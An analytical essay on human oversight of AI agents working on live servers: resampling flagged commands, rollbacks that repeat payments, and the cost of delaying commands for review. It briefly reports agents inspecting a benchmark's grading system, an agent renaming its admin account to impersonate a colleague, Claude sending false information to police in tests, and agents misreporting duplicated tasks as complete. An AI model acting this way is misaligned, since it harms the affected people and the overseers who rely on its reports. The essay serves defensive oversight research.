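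A leak is worse when researchers repeat a test. Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. Each run may start from a clean container, but the website keeps every form it receives. A model that submits the real form in one run out of 1,000 will probably do so at least once in a 1,000-run test, for the same reason as in the 63 per cent example.

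It can also be hard to tell whether a test environment is isolated. In four earlier incidents, a misconfiguration connected tests to the internet although Claude had been told they were offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search missed some affected transcripts and that the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

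After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but the evaluations can test how an agent treats outside services only if someone builds realistic imitations of them.

### Benchmarks on running clusters

Some benchmarks come closer to production than a single container does. Many use Kubernetes, software that runs containers across several machines and restarts them when they fail. AIOpsLab, which Microsoft Research developed with several universities, is one of the best known. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how AIOpsLab sets up an application made of many small services, introduces a fault such as a network failure, and simulates user traffic. The agent may have to detect, locate, explain or repair the fault,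 according to *RIVA* (2026), which used the benchmark in its experiments.

Simulated traffic can expose faults that don't show up on an idle system, but simulated users lose nothing when a service is down, and they don't change their plans because of an email. Gao and colleagues mention ITBench, which covers a range of IT automation tasks, as a complement to AIOpsLab. The developers of STRATUS, an agent with an undo function, tested it on both. Gao and colleagues also describe SREGym, a newer benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair failures in live Kubernetes systems.

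These clusters keep running during a task, so the effects of the agent's earlier commands persist for a while. Researchers usually clear the clusters between tasks. For *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the cause of a fault, an automated process restored a four-node cluster to a clean state before introducing each fault. It then checked that the fault was present, because Kubernetes sometimes repairs or hides faults by itself. An overseer who pauses a repair on such a cluster may therefore find that the repair is no longer necessary, which would never happen in an otherwise idle container.

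*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) lets the agent look up what it did in earlier incidents and how that turned out. This tests whether the agent learns from its past mistakes, but not whether it can work on a system that those mistakes have damaged.

InfraBench goes furthest in penalizing damage within a single attempt. The agent has full administrator rights, on anything from a container to physical servers. If it cuts off another machine or breaks a network route, it fails the checks that depend on it, and it can't get a new attempt by wrecking the environment. If the damage stops the checks from running, the attempt scores zero.

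The benchmark also tests what remains after a repair. Agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 per cent of those on whether the repair survived events such as a restart, and 38.9 per cent of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. Only two of the 12 tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure may not be typical. Leftovers would accumulate on a live system, but a benchmark that discards the environment as soon as the service works again would miss them.

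Even inspecting a system can destroy data. In one task, the agent had to recover a SQLite database whose write-ahead log still contained the missing data. Opening the database before copying the log could make SQLite clear the log and discard that data. This kind of mistake occurred at least once in 13 of the 18 combinations. The benchmark provided a fresh copy of the log for the next attempt, but on a real server, opening the database could have destroyed the only copy.

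Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the recorded commands for dangerous actions. They report that it flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, 22 of which were attempts to inspect the benchmark's own grading system. Only three were destructive file operations, or about one in every 5,500 commands reviewed. At that rate, 1,000 commands run on a lasting system would have a 17 per cent chance of including at least one destructive file operation.

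The true rate is probably higher. Those three flags came from only two combinations, so they can't include most of the SQLite mistakes. Adding one such mistake for each of the 13 affected combinations would bring the total to 16, or roughly one in 1,000. But all the extra cases come from a task that contains this trap, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary work either.

InfraBench scores depend less on time than on damage. An attempt usually has 30 minutes, after which the environment freezes and the checks run. The score is the weighted share of checks passed, so an agent that finishes after 29 minutes can score as well as one that finishes after three, even if users would have had no service in the meantime. No human takes part during an attempt, so nobody can approve a command, take too long to answer or change a file.

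### What a better test would measure

A test of permanence and deadlines could use the nearly full database server. The disk would keep filling at five gigabytes an hour, even while the agent waited for an answer. A script would simulate colleagues who edit files and attach volumes. Imitation email and payment services would run outside the snapshot and keep everything they received. The agent would do one task after another on the same server, with any damage from earlier tasks still there.

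Researchers could then measure several things that a resettable container hides:

- **Lasting damage:** how many commands in 1,000 cause a loss that nobody can reverse, how large the loss is, and how long it takes someone to notice.
- **Effects that survive a restore:** how many emails, charges and other changes remain in the outside services after the server goes back to an earlier state, including any duplicates.
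- **Outdated approvals:** how often something relevant changes between the check and the moment when the command runs.
- **The cost of delay:** how many minutes of outage or gigabytes of lost data result from holding commands, with harmless and harmful commands counted separately.
- **The reviewers' workload:** how many decisions each incident requires and how long the answers take.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on Kubernetes, outlines future experiments to measure the delay that security checks add to each of the agent's actions, the number of approvals per incident, and the time those approvals take. Researchers would also need to record what happens to the system while the agent waits.

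Resets would still be useful for testing whether resampling helps. Researchers would have to run the same server with and without resampling from the same starting state, and repeat this several times because one early accident can change the rest of a run. They would reset the server between these long runs rather than between commands or tasks.

The runs would have to be long because serious damage is rare. If commands are independent, about 3,000 must run without damage for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000. InfraBench recorded an average of about 900 commands for each combination of agent and model.

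Deadlines make this slower still. Testing a four-hour deadline takes four hours unless the researchers make the disk fill faster. But if the disk fills in four minutes, a human reviewer who needs ten minutes will always be too late. The researchers therefore have to simulate the reviewer's delay, shortened by the same factor, and the result is only as accurate as their assumptions about how long people take to answer.

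## Does asking for another command still help when effects are permanent?

Of the three responses, resampling relies least on resets, provided the overseer rejects the command before it runs. There is then nothing to roll back, so the safety of resampling depends on how often a harmful command still gets through.

### Resampling before anything runs

Suppose a checker reviews every command the agent proposes, and the harness asks for another whenever the checker flags one, until one passes. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful proposals that the checker flags (the detection rate), and *f* the share of harmless proposals that it flags (the false alarm rate). Assume for now that the proposals are independent of each other.

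A draw is harmful and passes with probability *p*(1 − *d*). It is harmless and passes with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Otherwise the checker flags it and the harness draws again, with the same probabilities as before because nothing has changed. The command that finally runs is therefore harmful with probability

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *p* is 1 per cent, *d* is 90 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent, this comes to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9405), or about 0.11 per cent. The harm rate falls from one command in 100 to about one in 940, and each command takes an average of 1.06 draws. About 85 per cent of the flags are false alarms, but each one wastes only a model call. Even a false alarm rate of 20 per cent would raise the harm rate only to 0.13 per cent. The detection rate matters far more. If it were 50 per cent, the harm rate would be 0.53 per cent.

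The checker reduces the harm here, not the new command. If the harness skipped every flagged command without drawing a replacement, 100 steps in 100,000 would do harm. With resampling, 106 would, because a replacement can also be harmful and get past the checker. But resampling lets the agent keep working, which matters a lot if the skipped command would have freed disk space.

The formula is the same whether or not the effects are permanent. But without resets, a harm rate of 0.11 per cent still means about a 65 per cent chance of at least one harmful command in 1,000.

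A 90 per cent detection rate may also be optimistic. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents working on command-line tasks in containers. They showed a language model the first part of each run and asked whether the run had already gone wrong beyond recovery. The model caught 18.2 per cent of such cases when it knew only the task's name and 28.8 per cent when it also knew the requirements. It wrongly flagged 2 to 3 per cent of the early stretches of successful runs. Judging a run is different from judging a command, but using a detection rate of 28.8 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent in the formula gives a harm rate of 0.73 per cent, not much better than having no checker.

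### When the model repeats its mistake

Resampled commands all come from the same prompt, including anything in it that the model has misinterpreted. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository with a `cd` command, which failed without printing anything. The model treated the lack of output as success and built a whole website in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23. Resampling at step 6 would probably have produced a slightly different command for the same wrong directory.

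False premises like this one were the most common cause of failure in the study, accounting for 30.7 per cent of 1,184 failed runs. In 57.9 per cent of the failed runs, including those caused by false premises, the agent already had the information it needed or could easily have checked it. A language model drafted these labels, and human annotators read the runs and decided each final label.

In the extreme case, the model has misunderstood something at 1 per cent of steps and every command it proposes there is harmful, while every command at all other steps is harmless. The share of harmful proposals on a first draw is still 1 per cent. If the checker judges each draw afresh and the harness keeps drawing until something passes, a bad step takes ten draws on average, but a harmful command eventually passes. The harm rate is therefore 1 per cent, the same as with no checker.

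A limit on the number of draws prevents this. With at most *n* draws, a harmful command runs at a share *p*(1 − *d*ⁿ) of all steps. For 100,000 steps and the same checker as before:

| Draws allowed | Harmful commands run, independent draws | Harmful commands run, repeated mistake | Harmless steps left without a command, repeated mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 2 | 106 | 190 | 248 |
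| 3 | 106 | 271 | 12 |
| No limit | 106 | 1,000 | 0 |

If mistakes repeat across draws, allowing a second draw lets through 90 more harmful commands and rescues about 4,700 harmless steps. Allowing a third lets through another 81 harmful commands and rescues only about 235 more harmless steps. The second draw may well be worth allowing where most damage is repairable, but the third looks hard to justify on a server where most damage is permanent.

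Repeated flags also tell the overseer something. In this extreme case, one flag means a 15 per cent chance that the step is a bad one, two in a row mean 77 per cent and three mean 98 per cent. So a second flag is a good reason to stop drawing and defer. (This fails if the checker repeats its own mistakes. A checker that goes by file names would flag the deletion of GitLab's placeholder file every time, however harmless it is.)

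How close are real models to the extreme case? The most direct measurement comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, who collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two answers by the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.906. The number of independent answers that *N* such answers are worth is

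*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

so 30 answers were worth about 1.1. Averaging 30 of them reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, where answers scattered evenly around the truth would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. Once the question was fixed, the draws were in fact independent of each other. They varied at random, but around the wrong number. Turning up the randomness setting changed the error of the average by about 1 per cent at most.

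These were small models, and they were estimating numbers rather than writing commands. Averaging helps only when errors cancel out, whereas an overseer needs just one acceptable alternative, so the figure of 1.1 probably makes resampling look worse than it is.

Studies of agents give similar results, though. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs scored 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details filled in for each tool. Resampling is therefore more likely to change these details than the sequence of tools. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, carried out an action twice after a network fault. When 868 cases were rerun under the same conditions, the outcome was the same in 96 per cent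 of them. Part of that agreement arises because some faults in the simulated services make a duplicate very hard to avoid.

Agreement between samples also does not show that a command is safe. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents behaved consistently on 61 pairings of a model with a hard task, and 52 of those pairings ended in an answer scored as wrong.

Asking a different model helps somewhat. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, errors correlated at 0.591 between models, so 30 draws from different models provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between more accurate models, which are the ones an overseer would want to use.

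Changing the prompt may work better than changing the model. Before asking for another command, the harness could run a read-only one and add its output to the prompt. In the website example, `pwd`, which prints the current directory, would have exposed the mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible in 92 per cent of successful runs, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs. This correlation doesn't show that adding a signal would have saved the failed runs, but adding one takes almost no effort to try.

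### When the problem shows up later

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer objects before anything harmful runs. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7 out of 27, and the first visible sign of it appeared around step 16. An overseer who becomes suspicious at step 16 can resample that command, but commands 7 to 15 have already run.

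In the median run, the agent had one step after the decisive error in which it could still have recovered. In 39 per cent of runs there was no such step, and in 239 runs there were more than ten. Whether the agent could still have recovered is a judgement made afterwards about what it did, and a person with a backup might have rescued more. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may detect errors sooner.

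*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find out what a restore would have achieved. In the 88 runs where the timing could be measured, the fault entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run's length. In a 100-step run, that would typically mean a mistake around step 18 and dozens of later steps built on it.

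Restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. In some of these, a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to state the agents shared, which restoring one agent doesn't repair.

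Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and no people have yet annotated the same runs to check its labels. Its choice of the faulty step was within one step of an earlier human label in 59 per cent of the 88 runs. Most of the runs were question-answering tasks, and none did damage outside its sandbox. The split between 35 and 56 therefore shouldn't be used to predict results in server administration. Nobody reran the agents from the restored states either, so "would have been enough" is an untested judgment based on recorded runs.

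The more useful finding for an overseer may be that agents rarely acted on evidence of their mistakes. In 68 runs, the record contained such evidence before the failure, and agents acted on it in only seven. Agents made some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, which is also what happens when a command is resampled from the same prompt.

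Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resampling any of those turns wouldn't have helped unless the new command checked whether the message had reached Alex. Restoring the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account's name back either.

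### How a rerun can repeat an effect

A restored agent can also do new damage, because it no longer remembers what it has done. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that replaces a cloud credential by requesting a new one, recording its identifier and then revoking the old one. The service creates the new credential, but the agent fails before recording it. After a rollback, the agent requests another. The account now has a working credential that isn't in the agent's records, so nobody is likely to revoke it.

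Programmers normally protect such requests with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognize and ignore a repeated request. If a payment program loses its connection and tries again with the same key, the service returns the result of the first payment. This works only if the program sends the same key again. An ordinary program can do so because it repeats the same instructions with saved values, but a language model writes the request afresh and may use a different key.

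*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference, and the bank carries out the transfer. A later step crashes, and the framework, the software the agent is built on, restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference, so the bank finds no match and sends Bob a second $500. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output.

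The test used the command-line agent Claude Code, running an open model called Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ten trials with one model can't establish a rate, because a true rate of 75 per cent could produce the same result. But the comparison leaves little doubt that the restore caused the duplicates.

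They also found reports of similar trouble in all 12 agent frameworks and coding tools they checked, including repeated emails in CrewAI and tools that run again when a LangGraph agent resumes. None of the 12 guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. The reports are mostly from users and don't show how often these problems happen.

Li's experiment gave a different result from the ten out of ten because its agents still had the first request in their context and could copy the key from it. When every service accepted keys, agents that repeated a request after a timeout reused the original key 432 times, and none of those repeats caused a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. A rollback deletes the first request from the context, so the key has to be stored somewhere the rollback doesn't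 reach.

### Can the agent check first?

An agent without a key can check whether the action has already happened and repeat it only if it hasn't. Strong models do this well. In Li's simulated services, the six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5 per cent of the cases where it had succeeded but the confirmation was lost.

The check fails if the request is still on its way. The agent looks, finds nothing and sends another, and then both arrive. This happened to the same six models in 56 per cent of cases. Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. An agent that finds no record can't tell whether the request was lost or is late. To guarantee that the job gets done when a request is lost, the agent must resend at some point, and a late request that arrives after that becomes a duplicate.

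Waiting before the check helps only if the longest possible delay is known. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, delaying the repeat until two minutes after the original gave the right result in 99 per cent of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait gave the right result in only 84 per cent. With keys available for every action, agents got the right result in 92 per cent of cases in under a minute of simulated time. Across all the faults Li compared, offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent.

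This matters for resampling too, because resampling assumes that nothing has run yet. A shell command that timed out may have sent a request that is still in transit. An overseer who treats that command as failed and asks for another risks a duplicate, as Li's agents did. The agent's report is little help, because agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the cases with a duplicate.

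A safeguard can make duplicates more common. Li added software that checked whether a request had already taken effect before allowing a repeat, and that told the model about this check. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human about 3 per cent of late requests, down from 12 per cent, and the share it duplicated rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The check was no better than the model at detecting requests still in transit.

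### Keeping a record that survives the rollback

Most work on long-running agents includes no rollback mechanism, so it doesn't address this problem. *Always-On Agents* found such a mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. Existing remedies keep a record of outside effects where a rollback can't erase it, and they differ mainly in how they decide whether a new request repeats an earlier one.

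Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the request, using the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a rounded timestamp. They also check for an earlier effect before repeating anything. This method reduced duplicates in tests with one model on two simulated tasks. But the key changes if the model changes a single character of an email, and Yagubyan's score of 0.69 suggests that agents often alter such details. The key also changes if the agent pauses so long before the repeat that the timestamp rounds to a different value.

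The system in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) matches requests exactly but handles a mismatch more carefully. When a program runs again after a repair, the system checks each action that changes something against a log of completed ones. If it finds a match, it returns the recorded result without contacting the service. Each log entry can be matched only once, so a program meant to make two identical payments can still do so. If the repaired program has altered or reordered the completed actions, the system stops replaying and goes back to handling calls one at a time.

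Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model for the comparison. It would ignore details that vary between attempts, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that define the intended action, such as the amount and the recipient. If those details match, the agent gets the recorded response. If the recipient has changed, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. This would handle rewording, which exact matching cannot, but the model could make mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues report no working version.

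Li suggests that the harness should attach one key to each intended action and replace any key that the model makes up when it repeats the action. When the harness attached keys and every service accepted them in the tests, 99 per cent of cases ended correctly. No record is complete unless the service cooperates. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which the agent's process died after an outside service had completed a step but before the agent could record it, so the agent's log couldn't show whether the step had happened. The system could refuse to repeat the step automatically, but it could continue without risking a duplicate only if the service recognized the repeat.

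### What the frameworks do when they resume

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks with fixed programs in place of a language model, so any repetition came from the framework. A ledger outside the framework counted every effect.

| Framework | Completed work after a restore |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Not repeated after a pause for approval, but repeated after a crash |
| CrewAI | Repeated |
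| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated in one of two patterns, as its documentation warns |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Not repeated |
| pydantic-graph | Not repeated, but after a crash in the middle of a step it can't resume at all |

According to CrewAI's documentation, its checkpoints resume without running completed work again. In the test, the completed step ran twice, but the framework's counter still ended on the correct number because it had been rebuilt from the start. If that step had charged a customer's card, the second charge would have appeared only on the card statement.

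LangGraph also mishandled approvals. In all 80 runs with live Claude models, an overseer who returned to an approval point and gave a different answer still got the consequences of the first answer. In one live run, the tool acted a second time with the old value. Separately, when two processes delivered an approval for the same paused step at the same time, the step ran twice in every trial. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times. This risk lasts as long as the approved step is running, so slower commands are more exposed.

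Khan's own add-on, REMIT, fixes both approval faults. It lets only one process use an approval and refuses the others before the step starts. This protection is off by default because LangGraph uses the same call to inspect a paused run and to resume it. When it is on, a colleague who only inspects a paused run uses up the approval, unless the request is marked as an inspection.

DBOS, an engine built to let programs survive crashes, passed every test Khan gave it. It records the result of each completed step and returns that result when the program runs again. It took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, but the difference hardly matters if a person took ten minutes to approve the command.

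But this kind of recovery relies on the program requesting the same steps again, while an overseer who rewinds an agent to resample a bad command wants it to do something different. The harness can replay recorded results up to the bad command, then sample a new one. It would also have to list in the prompt any outside effects that occurred after that point, such as a new credential, and the model would have to take them into account. Khan's tests of DBOS don't cover this, because their fixed programs never rewrote a request.

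## What does it cost to hold a command when the system is live and time is short?

Pausing a command before it runs leaves nothing to undo, but on a live system the delay itself can cause harm. A service that is down stays down during the review, and the database server's disk in the earlier example keeps filling at five gigabytes an hour. If the agent has changed the structure of the `orders` table in a transaction that is still open, PostgreSQL will usually lock the table until the transaction ends, so holding the agent's next command also stops customers from ordering. An access token that lasts an hour may expire before the approval arrives. If a company allows changes only between 2 and 4 a.m. on Sundays, a 40-minute job still waiting at 3:21 is delayed by a week.

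An overseer can avoid some of this by holding the command that opens the transaction, since a pause at that point blocks nobody. Once the transaction is open, holding the next command blocks every customer.

### What a minute costs

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on surveys of data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability. The latest major outage had cost more than $100,000 for 57 per cent of respondents, and more than $1 million for one in five. Of the outages that became public, 55 per cent were over within 12 hours. Spread over 12 hours, $1 million is about $1,400 a minute and $100,000 is about $140 a minute. These rates give only the order of magnitude, because the costs and durations come from different outages.

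Splunk's *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime* puts the cost much higher, at over $900,000 an hour, or $15,000 a minute. Splunk sells monitoring software, and its figure is for organizations that lose $300 million a year to downtime, so it is a poor guide for a small company.

The length of an outage is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that low-severity incidents stayed open longest, because they did so little harm that engineers could put off fixing them. *FixItFlow* (2026) measures the time from detection to resolution at Microsoft, but only for the two most severe classes of incident, which go straight to the engineer on call.

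Each minute of delay can also do more harm as an outage goes on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began when a fault in the company's automation deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Engineers restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but by then the failure had spread to the system that starts new virtual servers. That system holds a lease on each physical machine and has to check in with the machine every few minutes, which it couldn't do without DynamoDB. By the time DynamoDB returned, so many leases had lapsed that new ones timed out before the system could finish setting them up. Fixing that took another three hours.

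Expired credentials did further damage on Redshift, a data analysis service. They led automated software to replace machines when no replacements could start. Operators restored the last of the affected clusters more than 28 hours after the outage began.

### How long is a pause worth?

A pause pays for itself as long as the harm it prevents, on average, is worth more than the delay it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the command is harmful, *d* the chance that the review catches the harm, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of each minute of delay. The longest worthwhile wait is then

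(*p* × *d* × *L*) / *c*

With a 2 per cent chance of harm, an 80 per cent chance of catching it, a loss of $500,000 and a cost of $1,000 a minute, the limit is 8 minutes. If a backup means that the owner can repair the damage for $20,000, the limit falls to about 19 seconds, which is hardly enough for a person to read the command. The cost of delay matters just as much:

| Cost of delay | Permanent loss of $500,000 | Damage repairable for $20,000 |
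|---|---|---|
| $100 a minute | 80 minutes | 3 minutes |
| $1,000 a minute | 8 minutes | 19 seconds |
| $15,000 a minute | 32 seconds | 1 second |

Eight minutes is the upper limit, and a review that takes that long gains nothing. In this example *p* × *L* is $10,000 and delay costs $1,000 a minute, so each extra minute has to raise the chance of catching the harm by at least ten percentage points. Suppose a review catches 60 per cent of harmful commands after two minutes and 80 per cent after eight. The two-minute review prevents an average of $6,000 in losses and costs $2,000 in delay, while the eight-minute review prevents $8,000 and costs $8,000.

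The rule doesn't account for harmless commands that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the reviewer rejects 5 per cent of harmless commands, and each rejection prolongs the outage by 50 minutes, these rejections add an average cost of 0.98 × 0.05 × $50,000, or $2,450, per review. Subtracting this from the $8,000 lowers the limit on review time to about five and a half minutes. A reviewer who rejects 17 per cent of harmless commands does more harm than good even if the review is instant.

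It also assumes that every minute of waiting does the same harm. On the nearly full server, waiting does almost no harm for most of the four hours and then a great deal. If freeing the space takes half an hour, the overseer can wait up to three and a half hours with little harm, as long as the estimate of five gigabytes an hour is right. A sudden burst of writes would leave less time, so the harness should keep measuring the free space during the wait.

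Some losses don't fit into *L*. A large company can treat a 2 per cent chance of losing $500,000 as an average loss of $10,000 per command, but a company with $300,000 in the bank can't average over many commands because it would not survive the first loss. An injury to a patient can't be made up for with any sum of money. For commands that risk such losses, the owner can decide in advance to require a review every time and accept the longer outages that result.

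### Waiting for information

Economists met a similar problem in decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examine projects that permanently destroy something. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who compares only average values will choose the irreversible project too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk, because the comparison leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting.

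The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines the value of waiting as the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two immediate choices. Suppose, leaving the full disk aside for now, that deleting a storage volume that seems unused saves $2,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the volume holds the only copy of data worth $50,000. Asking the owner takes a day and costs $200.

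- Deleting now is worth $2,000 − 0.01 × $50,000 = $1,500.
- Keeping the volume for good is worth nothing.
- Asking first and deleting if the owner agrees is worth 0.99 × $2,000 − $200 = $1,780.

If the only choices are deleting the data and keeping it, deleting is better. Asking the owner first is worth $280 more, but only because the deletion is permanent. If a backup could restore the data for $1,000, deleting now would be worth $1,990, and asking the owner would waste a day.

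Waiting has no such value if the overseer won't learn anything more. If the owner has left the company and nobody else knows what is on the volume, the day's wait costs $200 and the overseer faces the same choice tomorrow.

The argument is also much weaker when waiting does permanent damage. In the OECD's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming that happens during a delay can no longer be prevented. The same problem arises when a hospital server's disk is filling up. Deleting the volume may destroy old records, but keeping it may leave no room for tonight's readings from the patient monitors. The overseer has to compare these permanent losses, because following "when in doubt, don't" would just mean accepting the loss that comes from doing nothing.

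There is little evidence on how large the value of waiting usually is. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. Something similar may well be true of servers. An overseer who doesn't know whether the volume holds test files or customer orders will learn more from checking the backup records for ten minutes than from refining an estimate of the value of waiting.

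### Deletions with a delay built in

Cloud providers keep some deletions reversible for a time by accepting the request at once and carrying it out later. AWS, for example, waits 7 to 30 days before deleting an encryption key. The agent can move on to its next command straight away, so the wait doesn't prolong any outage. AWS also disables the key during the wait, so most systems that still depend on it will fail while the customer can still cancel the deletion.

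Such a delay is easy to justify under the break-even rule because *c* is so small. If storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a deleted 650-gigabyte volume for another week costs about $15. In the example with a 2 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $10,000, and the delay gives people another week's chance to notice the mistake.

Delaying a deletion doesn't help someone who needs the disk space now. If the server moves deleted files to a trash folder on the same disk, a disk that was 97 per cent full stays 97 per cent full. An agent whose task is to free space may then look for an option that skips the delay, and an overseer should hold any command that uses it. Delays are also wrong for data that should disappear quickly, such as a medical record on a public web page.

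### Approved at noon, run at three

The system may change while a reviewer considers a command. The AWS outage began with this kind of delay between a check and the action that relied on it, although no person was involved. Several copies of a program were updating DynamoDB's network addresses, each working from a numbered plan. One copy correctly confirmed that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete outdated ones. The slow copy, still relying on its first check, overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that old plan along with all the addresses in it.

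The remedy is to test the conditions again just before the command runs. On the full-disk server, suppose the overseer holds a database restart at noon, with 20 gigabytes free. The reviewer decides the restart is safe if at least 10 gigabytes remain for the data the database must write as it shuts down. The disk is filling at five gigabytes an hour, so the approval is valid until 2 p.m. If it arrives at 1:30, the harness measures 12.5 gigabytes free and runs the command. If it arrives at 3, the harness finds only five gigabytes and sends the command back to the reviewer.

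The conditions have to cover whatever the reviewer relied on. In the earlier example, a colleague attached the unused volume during the pause, wrote new exports to it and detached it again. If the system only checked again that the volume was detached, the check would pass and the exports would be lost. Checking when somebody last wrote to the volume would catch the change. But a condition as broad as "nothing on the server has changed" would fail every time. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore measures both the share of invalid actions that go through and the share of valid ones that do, since a system that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

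*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the state in which the reviewer gave it. If someone approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid. It also expires after a while, and only one attempt can use it.

Testing the state just before a command takes effect shortens the gap in which the state can change, but doesn't close it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces this problem in web browsers to the lack of any way to check a page and act on it in a single step. To close the gap, the harness has to stop others from changing the relevant state, for example by blocking anyone from attaching a volume until its deletion is finished.

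Blocking others is expensive if it lasts as long as a human review. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compared several ways of protecting a transfer that waits for approval while other transfers draw on shared budgets:

| During the wait, the system | Unrelated transfers | The waiting transfer |
|---|---|---|
| locks everything | stop | goes through |
| locks nothing and checks again at the end | continue | fails if a competitor has used up the budget |
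| locks only the budget concerned | continue | goes through, and the competitor has to wait |
| reserves the amount needed | continue | goes through, and the competitor gets an immediate refusal |

In a larger test, checking again at the end prevented every breach of the budget, but it also invalidated every pending approval. Peng and Wu had set up competition for the same budgets, so this isn't what would happen on an ordinary server, but it does show how a reviewer could approve the same command repeatedly without it ever running. Reservations preserved every approval, though with 64 teams only 12 per cent of unrelated transfers got through during the one-second wait. Peng and Wu attribute this to queues in the prototype. Checking again at the end let through only slightly more, 14 to 18 per cent.

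A reservation on a server could mean setting aside 10 gigabytes for the restart or marking the volume as off-limits. The reservation needs its own time limit, or the volume will stay blocked all night if the reviewer goes home. It also works only if every program respects it. Peng and Wu's system can't protect state in a service that has no way to reserve or lock it.

### When nobody answers in time

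Every pause needs a rule for what happens if time runs out. The harness can run the command, refuse it, or take a smaller, reversible step.

If no reviewer responds, running the held command treats silence as approval. With a 2 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss, this costs $10,000 on average. Refusing the command costs $1,000 a minute until someone finds another way, so refusal becomes more expensive after ten minutes. If the damage can be repaired for $20,000, running the command costs only $400 on average, and waiting for a reviewer who may be asleep makes little sense. It therefore seems reasonable to run reversible commands by default and refuse irreversible ones, unless the outage itself is doing permanent harm. Running irreversible commands without a response would leave the overseer with no control on nights when nobody is watching.

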